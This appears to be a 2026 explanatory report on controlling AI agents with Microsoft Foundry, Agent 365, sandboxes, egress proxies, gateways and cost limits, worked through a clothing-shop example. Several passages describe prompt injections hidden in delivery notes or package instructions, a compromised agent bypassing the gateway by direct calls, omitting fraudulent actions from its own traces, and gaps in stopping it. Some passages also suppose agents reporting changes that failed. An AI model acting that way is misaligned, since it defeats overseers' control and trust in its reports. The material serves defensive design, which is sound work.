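dotnetpower's *CPU/memory sizing methodology and cost estimate* (2026), a developer's project log, recorded these rates for the Korea Central region in May. A core cost $0.000024 per second and each gigabyte of memory $0.000003. At those prices, a default sandbox costs $0.00003 per second, or about 11 cents an hour. Microsoft's free monthly allowance would cover 50 hours of it.

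The cost of the uniform job depends mostly on the wait:

| | Seconds charged | Cost of one job | Cost of 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runs throughout | 21,780 | $0.65 | $6,534 |
| Sandbox stops after 60 idle seconds | 240 | $0.007 | $72 |

The table's figures are based on the assumption that Azure charges the full rate while a running sandbox waits, and they exclude the free allowance and storage. GitHub, for instance, charges for the snapshots of stopped sessions in Copilot's cloud sandboxes. GitHub also measures memory by the amount allocated to a session, even if the agent uses only part of it, so an oversized sandbox wastes money whenever it runs.

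Fast resumption makes short timeouts practical. The shop can stop a sandbox almost as soon as it becomes idle if restarting takes a second, but might leave it running if customers would have to wait two minutes.

### Which addresses the code can contact

A separate kernel protects neighbouring workloads, but it doesn't stop a script from sending the hotel's data to a stranger over the internet. Egress controls address this risk and, according to Brady's November list, are generally available for Foundry's hosted agents. Microsoft explains the mechanism most fully for Container Apps Sandboxes. Hosted agents run on the same infrastructure, so their controls probably work similarly, although Foundry may offer different settings.

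Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each request with a list of rules. Microsoft's *Control egress* advises customers to start by denying everything and then allow as few addresses as the job needs. For the delivery script and the uniform job, the shop's rules might be:

| Order | Address | Type of request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The courier's price service | Read | Allow |
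| 2 | Delivery records in the shop's order system | Read | Allow |
| Default | Everything else | Any | Deny |

If the agent followed the instruction hidden in the delivery notes and tried to send addresses to an outside website, the proxy would block the request. It would also record the attempt, so the shop's developers could see what the agent had tried to do.

The order of the rules matters because the proxy applies the first one that matches. If the developers allowed all requests to the order system in rule 2 and denied refunds there in rule 3, rule 3 would never take effect, because every refund request would already have matched rule 2.

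Customers also choose how closely the proxy inspects traffic. Only the "Full" setting enforces a list of allowed and denied addresses, and it also blocks most traffic that isn't ordinary web traffic. "Partial" changes selected requests but doesn't support rules that deny them. With "None", traffic bypasses the proxy. A team could therefore have an egress proxy and still let its agent contact any address.

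The proxy can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent's code. The order system needs a key, for example, and the proxy can add it after the script's request has left the sandbox. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* calls this credential injection. Because the script never has the key, a hostile instruction can't make the script reveal it.

Fixed rules can't cover every case. The shop might want to allow 20 order look-ups for one customer but not 2,000. Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook* describes how the proxy can forward requests that match a rule to a Microsoft customer's own service for a decision. The shop would have to run that service and choose what happens if it fails. Denying requests is safer, but an outage would then stop the agent's work.

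### Sandboxes on a developer's own computer

Some agents, especially coding agents, work on a developer's machine, which also holds personal files and saved passwords. At Build in June 2026, Microsoft announced local sandboxing for Windows and GitHub Copilot to limit what agents can do on that machine. GitHub includes local sandboxing in the standard Copilot subscription and charges extra only for cloud sandboxes.

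Suppose one of the shop's developers asks Copilot to fix a bug in the delivery-cost code. A suitable policy, written here in plain words instead of a product's own format, might be:

| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The project's folder | Read and change files |
| Installed programming tools | Read and run |
| Saved passwords, keys and personal documents | Nothing |
| The company's store of approved software packages | Connect |
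| All other network addresses | Nothing |

With these rules, the agent could edit the code, install an approved package and run the tests. If an attacker put a prompt injection in a package's instructions to get the developer's keys, the agent could neither read the keys nor send them to the attacker. Having both restrictions protects the developer if one of them contains a mistake.

The agent could still delete everything in the project's folder, so the developer should keep a copy elsewhere. It could also write faulty code that passes the tests. Once the developer adds that code to the shop's live website, the code runs outside the sandbox with the website's permissions. Code from a sandboxed agent therefore needs the same review as any other code.

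The choice between local and cloud sandboxes depends partly on the job. A local sandbox costs nothing extra and gives the agent easy access to the developer's files. A cloud sandbox suits code from unfamiliar sources because it keeps the agent's code off the developer's machine, and it suits long tasks because it can keep running when the laptop is closed.

### What isolation can't prevent

A sandbox restricts where code runs and what it can reach, but it doesn't check whether a permitted action is sensible. Suppose the shop lets its agent change orders in the live production database. A customer writes "cancel the grey ones", and the agent cancels every order for a grey jacket instead of just that customer's two. Even a perfect micro-VM wouldn't prevent this, because the agent used a valid credential to send a permitted type of request to an approved address.

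Microsoft describes an agent with a workspace, a shell (a program for running commands) and an access token as having "a very real ability to break something expensive". Credential injection protects only against theft of the key, because the proxy would add the key to a mistaken cancellation request just as it would to a correct one.

The shop can reduce this risk by giving the agent fewer permissions. The uniform job only needs to read delivery records, so its credential shouldn't allow changes. In Container Apps, developers attach an identity (an account with its own permissions) to a whole sandbox group, so it makes sense to put jobs that only read data and jobs that change orders in different groups. The shop could also require a person to approve any action that affects more than one order.

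Some actions may not pass through the sandbox. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and issues refunds through its own tool, the sandbox's egress rules don't apply to those refunds. The shop then has to build limits into the refund tool, such as a maximum amount.

Snapshots can't reverse an action in the outside world either. Suppose the harness takes a snapshot, the agent refunds the hotel for 30 uniforms, and the sandbox then crashes. Restoring the snapshot returns the agent's files and memory to the moment before the refund, but the hotel already has the money. The agent has no record of the refund and might issue it again. To prevent this, the payment system could give each refund a unique number and reject any number it has already processed.

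## How central controls work across many agents

A sandbox limits what one agent's code can reach, but administrators can contain only the agents they know about. Suppose the clothing shop now has several agents. Customer service runs the order-change agent in Foundry, the sales team has built an agent in Salesforce, and the programmers use coding agents. The warehouse team has built a returns agent with LangGraph and runs it on AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents. It reads customers' complaints, examines photos of damaged clothes and issues refunds. It uses a model on Amazon's cloud for most steps and another in Foundry to judge the photos.

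Each team can see its own agent, but the shop's administrator has no single list of them all. According to Microsoft (2026), such an administrator needs to know which agents, models and tools are running, whether an agent may call a particular tool, which project caused last week's jump in spending, and where the company is breaking its own policies. The returns agent is a hard case because it runs on a competitor's cloud.

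### Agent 365 and Foundry

Microsoft introduced Agent 365 at Ignite 2025 as a control plane, a central place to organise and govern agents. Jason Gumpert, editor of the trade site MSDynamicsWorld, reported that it would focus on registration, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026. That month, *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) grouped its functions under observing, governing and securing agents.

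Shortly before Ignite 2026, Microsoft wrote that Agent 365 was evolving from a control plane into an "AI observability platform". The November additions fit that description and include a continuously updated view of agents' risk, analysis of AI's costs and returns, and a way to manage agents across several tenants (an organisation's separate Microsoft environments). All three are in preview.

Agent 365 relies on other Microsoft products for much of its work. According to Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, administrators see the list of agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Entra handles identity and access, Defender deals with threats, and Purview protects data.

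Foundry's controls are for the teams that build and run agents. The warehouse team might use them to find out why the returns agent became slower, while the shop's security staff would use Agent 365 to check who owns that agent and what it can access. Foundry and Agent 365 both list agents, record their activity and track their costs. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the Foundry Control Plane as an extension of Agent 365. A year later, Microsoft presents Agent 365 as an optional addition to Foundry's built-in controls and warns that the services "aren't interchangeable control planes".

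### Registering the returns agent

To add the returns agent to Agent 365, the administrator connects the shop's AgentCore account. Agent 365 then copies the details of that account's agents into its registry, and the warehouse team doesn't have to change any code. Microsoft says the registry shows where each agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms it also shows what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded.

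Foundry has a separate procedure for external agents, which became generally available at Ignite. Microsoft (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. The warehouse team sets up the agent to send its traces to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service. The traces use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, and include an ID for the agent.
2. The team enters the agent's name and the same ID in Foundry.
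3. It sends the agent a few requests and checks that the traces appear, usually within a few minutes.

The agent stays on Amazon's cloud at its existing address. Foundry can display the agent's traces step by step, score them continuously and use Insights to look for recurring problems. Microsoft's example is a fictional travel company whose agent passed every test before launch. Users then asked about carry-on bags and trips to several cities, which the tests hadn't covered.

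Registering an agent this way only gives Foundry a record of its work. The agent's requests to the refund system don't pass through Foundry, so Foundry can't stop a refund. In late 2025, Microsoft described another method, in which a company registers an agent through the AI gateway and administrators can then use Foundry to block it. An agent could therefore appear in Foundry's list even if Foundry can't stop it, so the administrator should check which method the team used.

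The warehouse team also has to decide whether traces should include message text. Foundry needs the text to score what the agent told customers, but messages about returns often contain names and addresses. Microsoft recommends turning off message text recording in production unless the team needs it.

### An identity and permissions

Many organisations use Microsoft Entra to manage employees' accounts. An Entra Agent ID is an account for an agent, so the shop can give the returns agent its own permissions instead of having it log in with an employee's password. The shop can then tell from its logs whether the agent or a person took an action.

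At Ignite, Microsoft announced that agents on connected platforms receive such an identity automatically. Microsoft says the feature is in preview and should reach all the listed platforms, including AgentCore, Salesforce Agentforce, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic's managed agents, in December. Administrators can use the identity to apply access policies, assess risk and revoke access. For example, a policy might block the agent from customer records while Entra rates its account as risky.

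Agents in Foundry can work with their own permissions or with those of the user. When a warehouse worker asks for a customer's payment history, an agent working with the worker's permissions can't show anything the worker couldn't open. An agent that processes returns overnight has no user present, so it needs its own permissions, which the shop should keep narrow.

Entra can block access only to systems that check Entra identities. If the returns agent reads a database on Amazon's cloud with an Amazon credential, the shop has to restrict that credential in Amazon's settings.

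In Foundry, administrators can also approve certain models, restrict the kinds of agents teams build and limit the container images hosted agents run. Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for enforcing rules on cloud resources, can check whether a team has connected an agent to an approved tool. Other controls, including the egress rules for hosted agents, act while the agent runs. These controls would not stop the warehouse team from choosing an unapproved model on Amazon's cloud.

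### Guardrails

Permissions determine what an agent can access, while guardrails in Foundry check users' messages, models' answers and agents' interactions with tools for risks. A guardrail might catch a customer's attempt to hide instructions in a complaint, or stop an answer that reveals someone else's address.

Standard guardrails can't cover every company's policies. For instance, the shop might forbid its agents to promise a refund by a particular date. Guardrails with custom rules are meant for such cases, but Brady lists them as a private preview, so most companies can't use them yet.

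Guardrails are also sometimes wrong. A rule against promising dates could miss "you'll have your money before the weekend" or block a harmless sentence about when the courier will arrive. The shop should test a rule on past conversations and count both kinds of error before using it to block answers.

The returns agent runs outside Foundry, so sending its traces there doesn't apply Foundry's guardrails to it. Foundry could score a bad answer, but only after the customer had read it. To check messages before they arrive, the shop can send the agent's model calls through the AI gateway, which can apply Azure's Content Safety filters.

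### Models and tools through one gateway

Azure AI Gateway began as part of API Management, Microsoft's product for controlling traffic between programs. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) describes the standalone version as a way to govern access to models and MCP tools across providers. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

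The returns agent would send its requests for models on Amazon and in Foundry through the gateway rather than calling the models directly. The gateway checks the agent's identity and limits, then forwards the request. The agent's code uses an alias such as "photo-checker", so the shop can replace the model without changing the code. During the preview, the gateway chose the destination by matching the model's name exactly, so each published model needed a unique name (InfoQ, August 2026).

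The administrator can write lists of tools to allow and block. These might let the returns agent look up a return but not change a customer's password. The gateway can also limit tokens and spending, switch to another model when one fails, and send its records to other companies' monitoring products, such as Datadog and Splunk.

Baeke gives the price as $500 per gateway per month, with the first 10,000 requests each month free and an extra $20 for every million requests above 10 million. Billing begins on 1 January 2027. If the shop's agents completed 100,000 tasks a month with twelve model calls each, they would make 1.2 million calls, and the gateway would add half a cent to the cost of each task. A team that ran a few thousand tasks a month would pay much more per task once it passed the free limit.

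The gateway can enforce its rules only on traffic that passes through it. In *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway*, Dan Rios (2026), an architect at Howden Insurance, explains that a program with the right permissions could still call Foundry's models directly after a gateway was connected. He had expected the connection to block such calls. Microsoft also states in its documentation that the gateway's controls apply to traffic routed through it, but an administrator who saw "connected" on the screen could easily assume that direct calls were blocked.

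Rios suggests two ways to close the gap. The shop can remove its agents' permission to call Foundry's models, disable Foundry's access keys and give that permission only to the gateway. It then has to check for permissions that an agent inherits from a wider group. Or it can put Foundry on a private network and restrict who can reach it, but the gateway's private networking is still in preview. The shop would need similar restrictions on Amazon's side.

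Sending everything through one gateway also means that if it fails, every agent that depends on it may stop too. The shop should decide in advance whether urgent tasks may use a direct connection. Any such connection should be temporary, because a permanent one would defeat the gateway's purpose.

### Fleet and Operations

Foundry's Manage page includes a Fleet view, which lists agents and other resources across projects and highlights their activity, token use, cost and policy violations. The Operations view tracks how well they run, including request counts, errors, delays and quality scores. Administrators can start with a whole Azure subscription and narrow the view to one project.

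Suppose the shop's bill doubles in a week. In Fleet, the administrator might find that most of the increase comes from the project with the photo model. Operations could then show that the number of requests has barely changed but each one uses twice as many tokens. A developer could find in the traces that the returns agent now sends every photo twice.

A separate Cost view shows spending forecasts, and other views cover compliance, model quotas (how much of each model a team may use) and gateways. Microsoft (2026) presents the cost tools as a way to plan an agent's costs, see where the money goes and find out why spending has changed. Fleet and Operations, both in public preview, help people decide what to block, but policies, permissions, gateways and budgets do the blocking.

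### A spending limit

A cost control in Foundry combines a budget with an action. The shop might set a monthly limit of $1,000, with an alert at 80% and a block at 100%. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) explains that Foundry keeps a running total and checks it whenever a request arrives. Once the total reaches the blocking threshold, new requests fail with an error until the next period begins or someone raises or removes the limit.

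The administrator can choose whether several agents share the budget or each get the full amount. With ten agents, a $1,000 budget could allow $1,000 or $10,000 of spending in total.

The limit is approximate. A request that crosses the threshold can still finish, so spending may end slightly above the budget. Foundry also calculates spending from a stored copy of the customer's negotiated token prices and, during the preview, doesn't reconcile its total with the bill. Microsoft says the total tends to be a little too high because the bill may include discounts that the stored prices don't. If the total were 5% too high, the shop's $1,000 limit would block requests at a real cost of about $952.

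A block can also stop an agent partway through a task. The returns agent might cancel a replacement jacket, then reach the limit before it issues the refund. Its developers should make sure it can recognise the error, save its progress and pass the case to a person. Raising the budget may not help immediately, because changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply.

For the returns agent, a Foundry budget covers only the model that judges photos. The shop could set a second limit at the gateway, which can also handle calls to Amazon's models. Rios found a built-in gateway policy that limits each caller's estimated spending, while API Management's documented policies limit only tokens and requests. The shop would still need to monitor refunds, since an agent could give away thousands of dollars while using only a few cents' worth of tokens.

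### Stopping the agent

Suppose the returns agent starts refunding coats that customers never sent back. The administrator has several ways to intervene, and each leaves something running:

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's Entra identity | New access to systems that rely on that identity | The program on Amazon's cloud and its use of Amazon credentials |
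| Remove its access to the gateway | Model and tool calls through the gateway | Direct calls to models and tools |
| Let a Foundry budget block it | New requests to the photo model | Calls to the model on Amazon's cloud, and refunds |
| Stop the program on Amazon's cloud | Further steps by the agent | Refunds it has already sent to the bank |

Revoking an identity may not take effect immediately either. Programs usually sign in with a temporary pass called an access token, which can remain valid for about an hour unless the receiving service checks for revocation. The fastest way to stop wrong refunds may be to disable the agent's account in the refund system itself. The shop should know who can do this outside working hours and practise it before an incident.

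### Coding agents in GitHub Copilot

Coding agents need different controls because they can change the software that other agents and employees use. Employers can limit which models their programmers use in Copilot. At Ignite 2025, Microsoft presented GitHub Agent HQ as a single place to manage coding agents and said that agents from other companies, including Codex, Claude Code and Jules, would become available in GitHub. It also promoted Copilot Metrics for tracking how teams use Copilot.

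The most useful check may be an older GitHub feature that lets a team require a person's approval before anyone, human or agent, adds code to the main version of a program. The rule applies regardless of which model wrote the change, but it helps only if the reviewer reads the code.

If the shop connects Copilot to its own router in Foundry, the programmers' requests become Foundry usage. A cost control on that router should be able to count and block them. The control wouldn't count requests that programmers send through Copilot's ordinary model menu, so the shop would have to manage those in GitHub.

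### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella makes a broader argument for controls like these in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He notes that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular lines of code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He concludes that a company should treat any frontier model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, even if nothing suggests that the model is malicious.

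Companies already manage such people by verifying their identities, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing damage (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Nadella therefore wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The company that provides a model shouldn't decide what the model may do, and the model shouldn't be able to change its own limits.

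He repeated the argument to an audience at Commonwealth Bank in Sydney in November. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) illustrates it with a brilliant analyst at a bank, whose ability doesn't give them the authority to sign for money from the bank's treasury account.

The comparison with employees has a weakness, though. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two agents that use the same model may follow the same hidden instruction. Nadella partly addresses this by asking companies not to depend on one model or let it check its own work. But models from different companies can share weaknesses too, and he warns that using one model to watch another can create "nested black boxes".

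His essay lists seven principles, which Microsoft's tools meet to different degrees:

| Principle | What the tools offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use more than one model | Routing and failover across providers | No requirement that a different model check the work |
| Record every action | Traces and gateway logs | An external agent's own code produces its traces |
| Test the whole system continuously | Continuous scoring of real conversations | The company still has to design tests for attacks and rare failures |
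| Control access independently | Entra permissions and gateway rules | Agents may have routes around them |
| Audit independently | Records that the customer can export | Microsoft may supply the agent's platform and its monitoring |
| Contain a compromised model | Sandboxes, revocation and blocking | No single switch covers an agent on several clouds |
| Disclose incidents | Evidence for an investigation | People have to investigate and notify those affected |

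The tools do best on independent control, because a permission in Entra or a block on a tool at the gateway applies even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Nadella traces this idea to the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. The gap Rios found matters because, until the shop closes the direct route to Foundry, a compromised agent with the right permissions can bypass the gateway's rules.

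The central controls are weaker at record-keeping. Nadella asks for "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action. The returns agent sends its own traces, so an attacker who took over its code could leave out the fraudulent refunds. Gateway logs and the refund system's records are better evidence because they come from outside the agent. If the shop follows Microsoft's advice to leave message text out of its traces, investigators may see that the agent issued a refund but not what the customer wrote to obtain it. The shop could compromise by keeping the text for a short time and restricting who can read it.

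Nadella's hardest demand to meet is for an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. A Foundry budget can't do this, because it lets the current request finish and new settings can take 15 minutes to apply. To stop the returns agent mid-task, the shop would have to combine actions in Entra, the gateway, Amazon's cloud and the refund system.

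### Agents outside the registry

All these controls are weakest against an agent that nobody has registered. An employee might install one on a laptop and give it access to work email without telling the IT department. To help find such agents, Microsoft described a feature of Agent 365 in May that detects OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. The feature uses Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices, to block the common ways of starting OpenClaw. It was available to customers in an early-access programme.

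At Ignite, Microsoft extended its controls for local agents, including ways to restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access. This should make administrators more willing to act. But Intune can manage only devices that a company has enrolled, so it wouldn't find an agent on an employee's home computer. A block on common methods may also miss an unusual one.

Another concern is that the shop could come to depend on Microsoft for the models, the harness, the identities and the records it uses to check them. Microsoft supports other companies' models, agents and monitoring products, as well as open standards such as OpenTelemetry and MCP. This makes it easier to move an agent or export its traces, but the shop would still have to rebuild its Entra permissions and gateway rules elsewhere. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches Agent 365, a parade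 of AI agents at Ignite 2025* expected companies to start with Agent 365 and later move to an approach that spans several platforms. With its 2026 connections to Amazon, Google and Salesforce, Microsoft is trying to keep its own tools as the central controls after that move.

Baeke notes that the connection between Agent 365 and the gateway is generally available. Foundry's cost controls are still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend them for production or offer a service guarantee for them. For now, the shop can use them for early warnings, but it should keep firm limits on refunds in the refund system, where they apply whichever agent, model or cloud sends the request.

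## How an agent is improved from records of its own work

Permissions and spending limits can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but the mistakes continue until someone changes the agent. Suppose the clothing shop lets customers change an order until the warehouse packs it. The order-change agent sometimes makes the change before checking whether the order has been packed, so a customer receives a grey jacket after the agent has confirmed a blue one. A developer can find the mistake in the traces and add a rule to the agent's instructions, but the new rule may cause problems with other requests.

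Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent that approves business trips. It approved a $4,800 trip without a vice-president's consent because it never called the tool that checks the budget. After its developers added a rule about expensive trips, the agent began to escalate emergency trips it had previously handled correctly. A different wording fixed the emergency cases but broke two others.

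Microsoft therefore treats improvement as a search. Agent Optimizer, introduced in June 2026, produces several versions of an agent's settings and scores each on the same cases, so developers can see what a change breaks as well as what it repairs. Microsoft's documentation explains this procedure and its limits in some detail, but it can't establish how much a typical agent gains.

### The four stages

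Brady divides the work into four stages:

| Stage | What the team does | Main tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish | Defines good work | Rubrics and human annotation | Preview |
| Identify | Looks for recurring failures in traces | Insights | GA |
| Optimise | Generates and tests changes | Agent Optimizer | Preview |
| Validate | Compares a candidate with the current version | Multi-turn evaluation | GA |

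If the team adopts the candidate, it becomes the baseline for the next round. Brady illustrates the loop with a quality curve that keeps rising, but the curve isn't based on measurements. A round can also end with no candidate worth adopting.

### Deciding what good work is

Microsoft recommends setting targets for quality, speed, cost per task and the location of data before comparing models. The shop could write its quality targets as a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work:

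- The agent checked that the order was eligible before changing it.
- It changed only the items the customer named.
- It told the customer about any difference in price.
- Its final message matched what the tools had done.

A language model usually applies the rubric, because nobody has time to read thousands of traces, but it can miss things that an employee would notice. For instance, it might approve a polite offer to exchange a swimsuit when the shop doesn't take back swimwear. With human annotation, experts rate traces and comment on them using their knowledge of the business, as Dotson reports. The returns manager could mark the swimsuit offer as wrong, and the shop could then add the swimwear rule to its rubric. Experts can also annotate golden datasets, which are sets of trusted examples for testing.

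Some faults appear only over the course of a conversation. An agent might promise a free change in its second message and charge for it in its fifth, though each message seems reasonable by itself. Microsoft (2026) offers single-turn evaluation, which scores one reply, and multi-turn evaluation, which scores the whole conversation.

A team with no tests can give Foundry a one-paragraph description of its agent, and Foundry will draft test cases and a rubric. Microsoft warns, however, that evaluators "are the ceiling" on what the optimizer can achieve. If the draft rewarded friendly replies but didn't check whether an order was still eligible for changes, the optimizer could produce a friendlier agent that still changed packed orders.

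### Finding a failure that recurs

According to Microsoft (2026), Foundry continuously scores whether an agent followed its instructions, chose the right tool and had evidence for its claims. The last check should catch an agent that tells a customer it changed an order when the change failed.

An agent's score can fall even if the agent hasn't become worse. Suppose exchanges score 95 on average and refunds score 75. If exchanges make up 80% of the work and refunds the rest, the overall score is 91. If refunds grow to half of the work after a big sale, the score falls to 85, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Microsoft also tells teams to look for broken tools and changes to the rubric, which can lower the score without any change in the agent.

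Insights links each recurring problem it finds to the conversations where it occurred. In the shop, it might find 50 conversations in which the agent called the change tool before the eligibility tool.

The finding is only a hypothesis. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) explains that AI generates the diagnosis and that the agent's owner should read the linked conversations before choosing what to fix. The cause may be unclear instructions, or the eligibility service may have failed for an afternoon while the agent carried on without an answer. Rewriting the instructions can't repair the service, so the shop would have to fix it separately.

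Replaying these conversations requires their text, so Microsoft's advice to leave message text out of production traces conflicts with its advice on improvement. The shop has to decide which matters more. When Foundry builds a dataset from traces, it removes private content by default, which reduces the risk to customers but may also remove a detail that caused the failure, such as an unusual address.

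Once the shop has confirmed an issue, a developer can select it and start Agent Optimizer from the same screen. This feature, Insights Optimization, is in public preview and currently supports prompt agents, which developers define with instructions and tools instead of their own code. Agent Optimizer as a whole also covers hosted agents, according to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026).

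Insights could also find a fault in the warehouse team's returns agent, but the team would probably have to write and test the fix itself because that agent runs on Amazon's cloud.

### Replaying old conversations

Foundry pins the agent's version so that every test uses the same starting point. It then gathers the conversations behind the selected issue, removes duplicates and takes a sample. Suppose 40 of the shop's 50 conversations remain.

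Foundry turns each recorded failure into a scenario for a simulated user, a program that plays the customer. The scenario includes what the customer wanted and the conditions needed to reproduce the failure. For example, the simulated user might ask to exchange a jacket and give the order number only when the agent asks for it. The agent responds and calls its tools again, so the test produces a new conversation instead of a new score for the old one.

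If there are enough conversations, Foundry divides them into a training group and a validation group so that no original conversation contributes to both. It uses failures in the training group to guide changes to the agent, then tests those changes on the validation group. Suppose the shop has 24 training scenarios, mostly about jackets, and the optimizer writes a rule that mentions only jackets. If some of the 16 validation scenarios are about shoes, they could reveal that the rule is too narrow.

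When there are too few conversations to form independent groups, Foundry can use one set for both purposes, and it reports that it did. Microsoft warns that such a result is not evidence that a change will work in new conversations. A developer who sees only a high score could miss this, so the shop should check which kind of test produced the score.

Before proposing changes, the optimizer runs the unchanged agent through the scenarios. Suppose the agent skips the eligibility check again in 18 of the 24 training scenarios and 12 of the 16 validation scenarios. The comparison then focuses on these repeated failures. Otherwise, a candidate could get credit for the four validation scenarios that the unchanged agent already handles correctly.

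Failures can disappear when a task is rerun, because a model's output varies from run to run or because the data has changed. For example, an order that the warehouse had just packed when the customer wrote may have arrived since, so the eligibility tool would now return a different answer. If no failure recurs, the optimizer has nothing to measure an improvement against.

Luck can still affect the result of this check. If the agent skips the eligibility check half the time in one scenario, a failure there has a 50% chance of disappearing on the next run even if the agent hasn't changed. A careful team would therefore run the unchanged agent several times before attributing the difference to a candidate.

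### Writing a candidate

Agent Optimizer uses two models in addition to the agent's own. One scores the agent's work and the other writes candidates. In June, Microsoft let customers use any chat model for scoring, but only seven, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, for writing candidates.

Diagnosis seems to be the most important part. A model that Microsoft calls the reflector reads traces of failed runs, looks for the cause and suggests specific edits. Microsoft found that using a stronger reflector improved results more than any other single change, including changing the agent's own model. It says this held for several types of agent, but gives no figures for the comparison.

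For the eligibility problem, the optimizer might propose these changes:

| Setting | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Help customers change orders that are still eligible. | Before changing an order, check its eligibility and wait for the result. If it isn't eligible, leave it unchanged and offer a return. |
| Description of the change tool | Changes an order. | Changes an order. Use only after the eligibility tool has approved that order. |

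The old instruction implied that the check should come first, and the candidate makes this explicit. Microsoft lists this type of edit among the optimizer's common improvements, along with clearer structure and specific output formats.

Testing candidates costs much more than writing them. Testing ten candidates on 200 conversations each, with twelve model calls per conversation, would take 24,000 calls, not counting those for the simulated customer or the scoring. QCon AI's *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), the abstract of a talk due in mid-December about shipping Agent Optimizer, also identifies evaluation as the main cost of a run.

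To reduce this cost, the optimizer tries each candidate on a small batch and fully tests only the promising ones, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft's Foundry Agent Optimizer reads failure traces to tune agent configuration* (2026). If it tried all ten candidates on 20 conversations and then tested three of them on all 200, the run would need 9,600 calls. The optimizer also keeps a pool of candidates that do best on different cases and bases new proposals on them, so it doesn't discard a version that handles refunds unusually well just because another has a better average.

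### Comparing the candidates

Insights Optimization scores each candidate in two ways. It compares the new conversations with evidence of the old failure to judge whether the agent has stopped making the mistake. It also uses a generated rubric to score the agent's general behaviour on a broader set of conversations. The general score may drop by no more than a set tolerance.

Suppose the shop allows a fall of two points and the run produces these results, which are invented:

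| | Unchanged agent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring failures repaired, out of 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| General quality, out of 100 | 86 | 85 | 79 |

Candidate A uses the wording above and is within the tolerance. Candidate B requires an eligibility check at the start of every conversation. B fixes all twelve failures but is outside the tolerance, because its agent asks for an order number even when a customer only wants to know, for example, whether a coat is waterproof.

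In its other runs, Agent Optimizer ranks candidates by a composite score from 0 to 1, which can rise despite a serious loss on one measure. Suppose a candidate raises the helpfulness score from 0.80 to 0.95 but lowers the policy score from 0.95 to 0.88. If the composite were a simple average, it would rise from 0.875 to 0.915, and the shop would get an agent that was more helpful but worse at following policy. Developers can avoid this by reading the results for each task, which Microsoft provides along with each candidate's token costs.

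### Whether to adopt the change

The developer reviewing Candidate A should start with the two remaining failures. Perhaps in both, the customer asked to change two orders at once and the agent checked only one. The developer could still adopt A, which is better than the current version, and add similar conversations to the tests for the next round.

However, twelve cases give only a rough estimate of a candidate's repair rate. If it repairs ten of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. The measured rate may also be too high because the optimizer picked the best of several candidates, a problem researchers have studied in automatic prompt revision.

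Making the order system reject every change to a packed order may be a better solution than rewriting the instructions. It would prevent the damage each time, whereas a model can fail to follow even a clear instruction. Insights Optimization can't propose such a rule because it edits only instructions and tool descriptions. The shop should add the rule and also adopt the new wording, so that the agent explains the problem to the customer instead of repeatedly attempting a change that the system will reject.

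Microsoft has also seen candidates pass every test and then do worse on requests that the tests didn't cover. Its November guide for hosted agents therefore adds a test on conversations that the optimizer has never used and a review by an engineer. The new version handles only some live conversations at first, and the team can restore the old version if the new one does badly. Microsoft was developing a built-in version of this gradual release in June, but in the November guide the customer still has to supply the routing.

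### Tests that change real orders

Human approval is required only to adopt a candidate. During a test, the agent calls its real tools, and Microsoft warns that a run can alter connected systems even if nobody adopts a candidate.

If the shop ran the unchanged agent and five candidates through all 40 scenarios, an agent might change an order or email a customer in any of the 240 conversations. A sandbox around the agent's code wouldn't prevent this if the agent could still reach the live order system.

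Microsoft recommends read-only access or separate test systems with their own permissions. Read-only access would protect the orders, but the change tool would fail, so the shop couldn't test the rest of the task. A copy of the order system with invented customers would be more useful. The shop could reset it before each run to a mix of packed and unpacked orders, which would also solve the problem of old orders whose status has changed.

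Tests can also cost money and use up capacity outside Foundry. If the courier charged for each price look-up and allowed only 100 a minute, a large test could add to the shop's bill and delay quotes for real customers. The shop should estimate how many tool calls a test will make before starting it.

### Skills learned from conversations

Agent Optimizer can also save what it learns as a reusable skill. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents this preview feature as a faster way to fix repeated mistakes. From records of many product exchanges, it might produce a procedure: find the order, check its eligibility, check the stock, explain any difference in price and then make the change. The agent could use the skill for exchanges without applying it to questions about fabrics or delivery times.

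A skill learned from past work can also preserve bad habits. Suppose the agent often waived the delivery charge when customers complained, and those conversations scored well because the customers left happy. The new skill could make the waiver standard practice. The returns manager should therefore read the skill as carefully as they would read a new procedure for staff.

### Lower cost at the same quality

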